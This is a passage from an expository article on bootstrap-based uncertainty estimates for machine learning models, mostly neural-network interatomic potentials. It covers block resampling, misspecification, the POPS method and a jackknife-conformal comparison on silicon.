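| 10 | 11% | 92% | 80% |

Networks need a modified version. The original network's own training error appears in every gap between a refit and the original, so the gaps are no longer independent and S includes the training part twice. Lam's simplest remedy is to measure the spread of the refits around their own average with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which requires at least two refits. If the original is an ensemble, each refit should be an ensemble of the same size. Five refits of a five-network ensemble bring the total to 30 networks, while the shortened bootstrap takes about as much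 computation as 6.5 networks.

The proof also assumes that the number of networks in each ensemble grows in proportion to the amount of data. With only five networks, the method relies on each network's training error being roughly normal. It also needs the ordinary bootstrap's conditions to hold, and these can fail when a model has as many parameters as data points.

Other shortcuts avoid retraining. *Neural Bootstrapper* (2020) trains a single network that takes the weights of a bootstrap sample as an additional input. Given new weights, the network imitates the prediction of a refitted model with very little computation. The paper criticizes earlier shortcuts for failing to reproduce the true bootstrap distribution or for needing too much computation. The method's imitated refits all come from one training run, so their spread can't include the differences between separate runs.

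Jain and Bates tried influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would move the fitted parameters, as in the infinitesimal jackknife. They applied them to the last two layers of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and built 100 approximate refits from one trained model. The resulting uncertainty was about ten times smaller than an estimate from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at prediction time. They think the gap exists because refits built from a single trained network leave out the randomness of training. Dropout is a questionable benchmark because its spread depends on a rate that the user sets, but an error bar from one solution will still miss the differences between solutions.

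### Language models

The largest language model these researchers refitted is TinyBERT, which Jain and Bates used for a news task. It has 14.5 million parameters, and Chinchilla has almost 5,000 times as many. Every refit started from the same pretrained model and repeated only the final training on news articles, so the measured spread leaves out any variation from pretraining on different text or with a different seed.

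For a model that a lab can afford to train only once, a single refit would double the training cost and give an interval about five times too wide. Published bootstrap error bars for large language models come from resampling benchmark questions, tasks or votes without retraining the network, so they don't include how much the score could change in a second training run with the same recipe.

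## Interatomic potentials: correlated data, unfamiliar structures and imperfect models

Materials scientists work with networks small enough to retrain a hundred times, so they can check how well the spread of the refits matches the real errors. Each network is an interatomic potential, a formula that calculates the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. It also gives the forces, because the force on each atom points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. A simulation program uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, recalculates them, and repeats this up to millions of times.

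The reference method for energies and forces is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation. It takes so much computation that researchers normally use it for at most a few hundred atoms. They build a machine-learned interatomic potential by fitting a model to DFT results for thousands of small arrangements of atoms, called configurations, and then run it on far larger systems. The model can do this because it sums one contribution per atom, and each contribution depends only on the neighbors within a fixed distance.

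DFT labels have almost no noise, because repeating a calculation gives the same answer. A potential's errors therefore come mostly from gaps in the data and the limits of the model. Users care less about the training configurations than about quantities such as a crystal's stiffness or the energy needed to remove an atom from it. Checking these quantities with DFT often takes too much computation, so users rely on the error bar.

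### One hundred networks for carbon

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, compared four kinds of error bar on carbon. Their dataset has 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene, which is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Most come from DFT simulations of moving atoms at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) and above. They trained on 90% of the configurations, tested on the rest, and made four ensembles of 100 networks:

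- The bootstrap ensemble trained each network on configurations drawn with replacement.
- The random-start ensemble was an ordinary deep ensemble.
- The dropout ensemble used one trained network and switched off a different random tenth of its nodes for each prediction.
- The snapshot ensemble saved copies of one network at intervals of 100 passes through the data, late in its training.

The bootstrap drew whole configurations because the forces on neighboring atoms are related. This is the cluster bootstrap, with one configuration as the group.

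On the test configurations, the spread of the bootstrap ensemble followed the size of the errors more closely than any other spread, but it was often too small, especially for forces. The ensemble's average prediction had the lowest force error of the four, at 3.4 thousandths of an electronvolt per angstrom against 4.9 to 5.6 for the others, but its spread was smaller than even that error. The dropout spread was about as large as the average error or larger, so Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that dropout may be preferable. But as with Jain and Bates's dropout estimate, the user sets the width of the spread, so it may not match the errors as well on other data.

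They think the bootstrap spread was too small because the configurations are successive snapshots of the same simulations. Two snapshots taken a moment apart are nearly identical. When a bootstrap sample omits one, it usually contains the other, so the refits all learn from almost the same information.

This is probably only part of the cause. Kurniawan and colleagues chose the test configurations at random from the same data, so many of them also have near-copies in the training set. That should make the test errors small too, yet the spread was too small even compared with those errors. Some of the error was probably common to all the networks, and regrouping the data can't reveal that kind of error.

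*Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations* (2025) describes a similar ensemble of 25 force networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data. If the draws are without replacement, the part of the spread that comes from the data is half the correct size, as in the Chinchilla refits. This does no harm if the user only wants to rank atoms by force uncertainty, but it matters if they read the spread as an error in physical units.

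### Resampling a series in blocks

Snapshots from one simulation form a series, in which each point resembles the points just before and after it. Suppose the correlation between neighboring points is ρ, between points two steps apart ρ², and so on. The mean of a long series of n points then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where σ² is the variance of one point. With ρ = 0.9 the second factor is 19, so 1,900 snapshots are as informative as 100 independent ones. An ordinary bootstrap leaves this factor out, and its standard error is 4.4 times too small.

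Hans Künsch proposed the standard remedy, the block bootstrap, in 1989:

1. Choose a block length ℓ, and list every run of ℓ consecutive points in the series. The runs overlap, so there are n − ℓ + 1 of them.
2. Draw n/ℓ runs at random with replacement and join them end to end.
3. Refit the model to the joined series, and repeat.

Points within a block keep their original neighbors, so the refits reflect the dependence between them, which breaks only where two blocks join. In 1994 Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano proposed using blocks of random length, so that the joins do not fall in the same places in every resampled series.

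The block length matters a great deal. With ρ = 0.9 and a very long series, the bootstrap standard error of the mean is the following share of the correct one:

| Block length | Share of the correct standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary bootstrap) | 23% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 100 | 95% |

Blocks should therefore be much longer than the stretch over which points are correlated. But a series of 1,000 points has only ten non-overlapping blocks of 100, and the bootstrap is unreliable with so few groups, as it was for benchmarks built from a few templates.

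An analyst who has a good model of how the series evolves can avoid resampling in blocks. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, studied how to control a system whose next state depends linearly on its current state and the control signal. They estimated the coefficients by least squares and applied a residual bootstrap, generating each new series step by step from the fitted equation, which gives the series the right dependence. In a one-variable example, the bootstrap variances reflected the true errors well. A controller that took these variances into account did far better in the worst runs during the early steps, when estimates were poor. The example met the method's conditions, since the equation had the right form and the noise was independent. If the equation is wrong, the simulated series have the wrong dependence, and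 blocks are safer.

For the carbon data, an analyst could resample whole simulations or stretches of each one, but Kurniawan and colleagues did neither. The simulations cover a limited set of temperatures, so there might be too few to resample whole. Resampling longer stretches would at least remove the near-copies, and splitting off the test set by simulation would make the test errors more realistic.

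### Stretched crystals

None of this helps with structures missing from the data. To test such structures, Kurniawan and colleagues stretched or compressed a perfect crystal at absolute zero by up to 10% and calculated the energy per atom at each size with both the networks and DFT. The true energy curve is lowest at the natural size and rises on both sides. The training data included graphene stretched or compressed by at most 3%.

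For graphene and graphite, all four ensembles were accurate near the natural size, with the DFT value within one standard deviation. Farther from that size, the errors grew, often faster than the ensemble spread.

The results for diamond were much worse. Most of the DFT values lay outside the error bars, even though the training set had 759 diamond configurations. As the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the spread stayed small. The predicted vibration frequencies were also wrong, and their error bars often missed the DFT values despite being wide in places.

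Much of the error comes from the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues summarized each atom's surroundings with two numbers that capture 98% of the variation in the training set, and plotted them. The surroundings in the diamond test hardly overlapped with any in the training data, and those in very compressed graphene and graphite also fell outside the training range. The training configurations came from simulations in which heat had displaced the atoms, whereas the test crystals were perfectly regular, which may be why a familiar material gave inputs unlike those in the training set.

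The spread is harder to explain. It grew modestly at first as the crystals left the training range, but then levelled off or shrank while the errors kept growing. This happened for every kind of ensemble and every form of carbon, although for graphene and graphite the researchers had to stretch or compress the crystal by up to 20% to see it. An ensemble of SchNet models, a different kind of network, was also overconfident outside the training range, and its spread levelled off in some cases.

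Kurniawan and colleagues first suspected that the networks' activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, stopped the spread between networks from growing far from the training data. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, and if most nodes were stuck at one of these limits, each network would give a nearly constant answer. For graphene squeezed to a lattice spacing of 2.0 angstroms, the last layer's outputs were at the limits, while at 2.3 angstroms, where the spread was larger, they were more varied. But the outputs were also at the limits near the natural spacing, inside the training range, so the researchers did not consider the explanation sufficient. This counterexample is not decisive, because the training data would keep the spread small there anyway. Testing another activation function would be more informative, but they leave that to future work. They also suggest that the networks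 may have too little information far from the training data for their predictions to differ in a meaningful way.

Raising the dropout rate widened the error bars but did not make them reliable. At 80% dropout, the networks could no longer learn the task, and the energy curves became flat.

The spread may therefore be small because the input is familiar and the prediction good, or because the input is so unfamiliar that all the networks make similar errors. Only a comparison with the training data or a new DFT calculation can distinguish the two cases.

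### A straight line fitted to a curve

Earlier cases showed that refits cannot reveal a wrong shape. A line fitted to a noiseless curve shows how large the resulting error can become. Suppose an analyst draws points with x evenly spread between 0 and 1, sets y = x² with no noise, and fits a straight line. In a large dataset, the least-squares slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

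$$\frac{\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac1{12}}=1.$$

The line must also pass through the average point (1/2, 1/3), so it is y = x − 1/6. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, where the true value is 4, an error of about 2.17.

For the pairs bootstrap, the standard error of the prediction at x = 2 works out at about 0.49/√n for n points. Typical 95% intervals are:

| Points | Interval at x = 2 | True value |
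|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 to 1.93 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1.824 to 1.843 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.832 to 1.834 | 4 |

More data narrows the interval but does not reduce the error. The bootstrap is working as intended, since it accurately estimates the prediction of the best straight line. The misfit also causes errors inside the range. At x = 0.5 the line is 0.083 too high, but with 10,000 points the interval extends only about 0.0015 either way.

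This situation, in which no setting of the parameters reproduces the truth, is called misspecification. Under misspecification, the best parameters also depend on where the data lie. If x runs from 1 to 2 instead, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, with a slope of 3 rather than 1. Bootstrapping the first dataset would give a very narrow interval around 1, and bootstrapping the second would give a similarly narrow one around 3. Each interval would be correct only for the population its data came from.

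Distribution shift causes errors here because the model has the wrong form. A quadratic fitted to the same points between 0 and 1 would recover y = x² exactly and predict 4 at x = 2. But a neural network could match the curve almost perfectly between 0 and 1 and still give a bad value at x = 2, because the data don't determine its behavior there.

### Parameters that match one point exactly

Misspecification is often the largest source of error in potentials fitted to far more data than they have parameters. Swinburne and Perez (2024) designed an error bar for this case in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*. They start from a defect in Bayesian fitting, a method that gives a probability distribution over the parameters.

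Usual fitting criteria score each parameter setting separately by its average error over the data, then average those scores over the distribution of settings. The ideal distribution then puts all its weight on the single best setting, so the parameter uncertainty vanishes with enough data, as the bootstrap interval for the line does.

A better criterion averages the predicted distributions over all the settings, then scores the average by the logarithm of the probability it gives to each observed value. If the labels have noise of size ε, a single setting that misses a point by d incurs a penalty of about d²/(2ε²) there, which is 5,000 for a miss of 0.1 and noise of 0.001. The penalty is far smaller if the distribution gives some weight to settings that match the point. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows without limit unless the distribution includes, for each training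 point, a setting that matches it.

Swinburne and Perez call the set of all parameter settings that reproduce one training point exactly its pointwise optimal parameter set, and their method is known as POPS. From each set they take the setting that raises the average error over the whole dataset the least. For a linear model this has a formula:

$$\hat\beta^{[i]}-\hat\beta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X_i\,\frac{e_i}{h_i},$$

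where e_i is the residual of point i and h_i is its leverage. The formula for the jackknife is the same except that it divides by 1 − h_i. With n points and p parameters, the average leverage is p/n, so matching a point typically moves the parameters about n/p times as far as leaving it out does. The jackknife's shifts shrink as data accumulate, whereas the POPS shifts stay about the same size.

Making the straight line match the point at x = 1 gives y = 1.25x − 0.25, and making it match the point at x = 0 gives y = 0.75x. Together, the lines for all the points cover the curve between 0 and 1, however many points there are. At x = 2 the lines give values between 1.50 and 2.25, while the true value is 4. POPS measures misfit within the range of the data, so it also fails when a model with the wrong shape is used to extrapolate.

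Swinburne and Perez found in their tests that directly using the collection of pointwise parameter settings underestimated typical errors. They therefore draw a box around all the settings, with sides along the main directions in which the settings vary, and sample parameters uniformly from it. For a tungsten potential with 1,596 parameters and about 130,000 training values, the calculation took around 20 minutes on one processor core.

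They argue that resampling is inadequate here even for neural networks, because refits differ mainly in where training ends, and the size of that difference is not clearly related to the error.

POPS needs labels that are almost free of noise, since otherwise it would match the noise too. The data must greatly outnumber the parameters, and the model should not extrapolate strongly. Swinburne and Perez say that in practice the method tends to overestimate uncertainty where training data are thin, but they still recommend a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The formula above also needs a linear model. For other models, finding a good match for every point is an unsolved practical problem.

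### Tungsten, and a correction to a universal potential

Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested POPS on material properties. They trained a tungsten potential on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components from deliberately varied configurations, and sampled 500 potentials from the POPS box. On test configurations, the DFT value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces.

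These figures are good but not perfect. If the DFT value behaved like one more draw from the ensemble, it would fall outside the range of the other 500 draws only 2 times in 501, or 0.4%. In the earlier test by Swinburne and Perez, at most 2% of values fell outside the range, and 0.2% did with the most data. The later study gave low-energy configurations extra weight, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

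The team then used each potential to calculate properties that were not in the training data. The table gives the average ratio of the original potential's error to the standard deviation of the 500 predictions. If the error bars were correct and the errors normally distributed, this ratio would be 0.80. The last column gives the width of the bars, worked out from this value.

| Property of tungsten | Cases | Average error ÷ spread | Width relative to a correct error bar |
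|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of other crystal structures | 12 | 1.21 | 0.7 |
| Volume of other crystal structures | 12 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Resistance to compression | 13 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 5 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Energy of surfaces | 11 | 0.24 | 3.3 |

The error bars for four of the five properties were within a factor of 1.5 of the right width, without adjustment to any of these properties. For surfaces, they were three to four times too wide.

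In all 53 cases the DFT value lay between the smallest and largest of the 500 predictions. This test is not very demanding, because 500 draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on each side of the mean. The cases are also not independent. The potential's energies were too low for 11 of the 12 crystal structures and its surface energies too high for 10 of the 11 surfaces, so most of the errors in each group may have a single shared cause.

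Perez and colleagues also looked at the energy barrier for an atom to hop into a neighboring empty site. The original potential overestimated this barrier by about 0.5 electronvolts, and the spread of the ensemble was about the right size for that error. The barrier matters because the hopping rate depends on it exponentially. To avoid repeating every calculation 500 times, they tried a formula for how a relaxed structure shifts when the parameters change. It agreed with the full calculations to within 4%.

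Their last test extends POPS to MACE-MPA-0, a universal potential, meaning that one neural network covers most of the periodic table. The network describes each atom by 256 numbers before calculating the energy. Perez and colleagues fitted a linear correction to the network's errors using those numbers as inputs, and applied POPS to the correction. About 1% of energies fell outside the resulting bounds. They trained and tested the correction on separate halves of a dataset, but MACE-MPA-0 had already learned from that dataset, so the test does not show how well the bounds work on new materials.

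Other researchers have also used the method. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) uses the POPS distribution to calculate how errors in a potential affect the rates of rare events. It suggests that treating only a network's linear parameters as uncertain may give a conservative upper bound. This needs testing, because the rest of the network doesn't change between draws, and any error it causes may not change either.

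### A rival method and what remains disputed

Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, compared POPS with a jackknife-based method on a database of silicon configurations, using two linear potentials with 223 and 5,476 parameters. The jackknife-based method leaves out one whole configuration at a time, using a formula that avoids refitting. The resulting spread shows which predictions are least certain, but not how large their errors are. A single multiplier, chosen so that the error bars fit held-out forces, sets the size of the error bars.

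Without the multiplier, this jackknife measures nearly the same thing as a bootstrap of configurations, and its intervals were far too narrow. The nominal 95% intervals contained the DFT value for only 8 of 20 material properties with the small model and 5 of 20 with the large one. A multiplier of roughly five to six, set from the held-out forces, raised these counts to 17 and 15. POPS did about equally well on properties without a multiplier, with counts of 15 and 17.

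The two models differed more on forces. Kermode measured how often a nominal 90% region contained the true force on an atom, first on ordinary test configurations and then on cracks and dislocations (lines along which a crystal's rows of atoms are out of step). For the second test, Kermode refitted both models to data without cracks or screw dislocations. The jackknife's multiplier in this table comes from configurations held out of the training set, and the Bayesian fit also has a fitted multiplier.

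| Method | Small model, ordinary | Large model, ordinary | Small model, left out | Large model, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife with multiplier | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| POPS | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Bayesian fit with multiplier | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

POPS did better than Kermode's jackknife on the left-out structures with the small model and much worse with the large one. The jackknife is steadier, although it covered only 77% of the atoms in dislocations with the small model. Kermode made the comparison, but it includes the results that favor POPS.

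Kermode's main objection is that the size of the POPS box depends on settings that the theory does not fix. The formula divides by the leverage, so matching a point that has almost no influence on the fit requires an enormous change in the parameters. A box built from every energy and force in the silicon data gave a physically absurd spread of 2 × 10¹² meV per atom for the energy of the perfect crystal. The published software avoids this by using only the half of the data with the highest leverage. That works in practice, but it weakens the argument for the method, because that argument requires a match for every point.

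The box also depends on the ridge penalty in the fit. When Kermode varied the penalty for the small model over the range in which the calculation is numerically stable, the spread in the crystal's energy changed by a factor of about 60. Rewriting the same model in different coordinates also changed the box, because its sides then pointed in different directions.

Like any recalibration, the jackknife's multiplier can fail outside the range of the held-out data. In the straight-line example, a multiplier chosen on held-out data between x = 0 and x = 1 would give a standard error of about 0.33 at x = 2, where the error is 2.17. More elaborate recalibration does not remove the problem. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports better error bars for another universal potential, MACE-MP-0, from an adjustment that varies from atom to atom. But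 when Kermode tried a similar adjustment on the large silicon model, coverage on the left-out cracks and dislocations fell from 0.93 to 0.87. Atoms near a dislocation can look like ordinary atoms, whose error bars the adjustment had learned to narrow.

Neither method detects an error that all the relevant training configurations share. Both silicon models gave energies too low for an extra atom in the crystal, by 0.4 to 0.6 electronvolts with the large model and 1.2 to 1.7 with the small one. For all three positions of the extra atom that Kermode tested, the 95% intervals missed the correct energy. Every training configuration with such a defect was a snapshot from a high-temperature simulation, while the tests used the atoms' resting positions. Leaving out one snapshot hardly changes the fit, because the others contain the same error.

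Kermode could still estimate this error from the training data. The models' errors on the hot snapshots changed steadily with the amount of thermal motion, so Kermode fitted that trend and extended it to zero motion. This predicted errors of 0.38 electronvolts for the large model and 1.58 for the small one, close to the actual errors. Widening the error bars on the defect energies by such estimates raised coverage to all 20 properties for the small model and 18 of 20 for the large one. Kermode devised the correction after seeing which properties had failed, so these counts are optimistic. Adding cold defect configurations to the training set is a more direct remedy.
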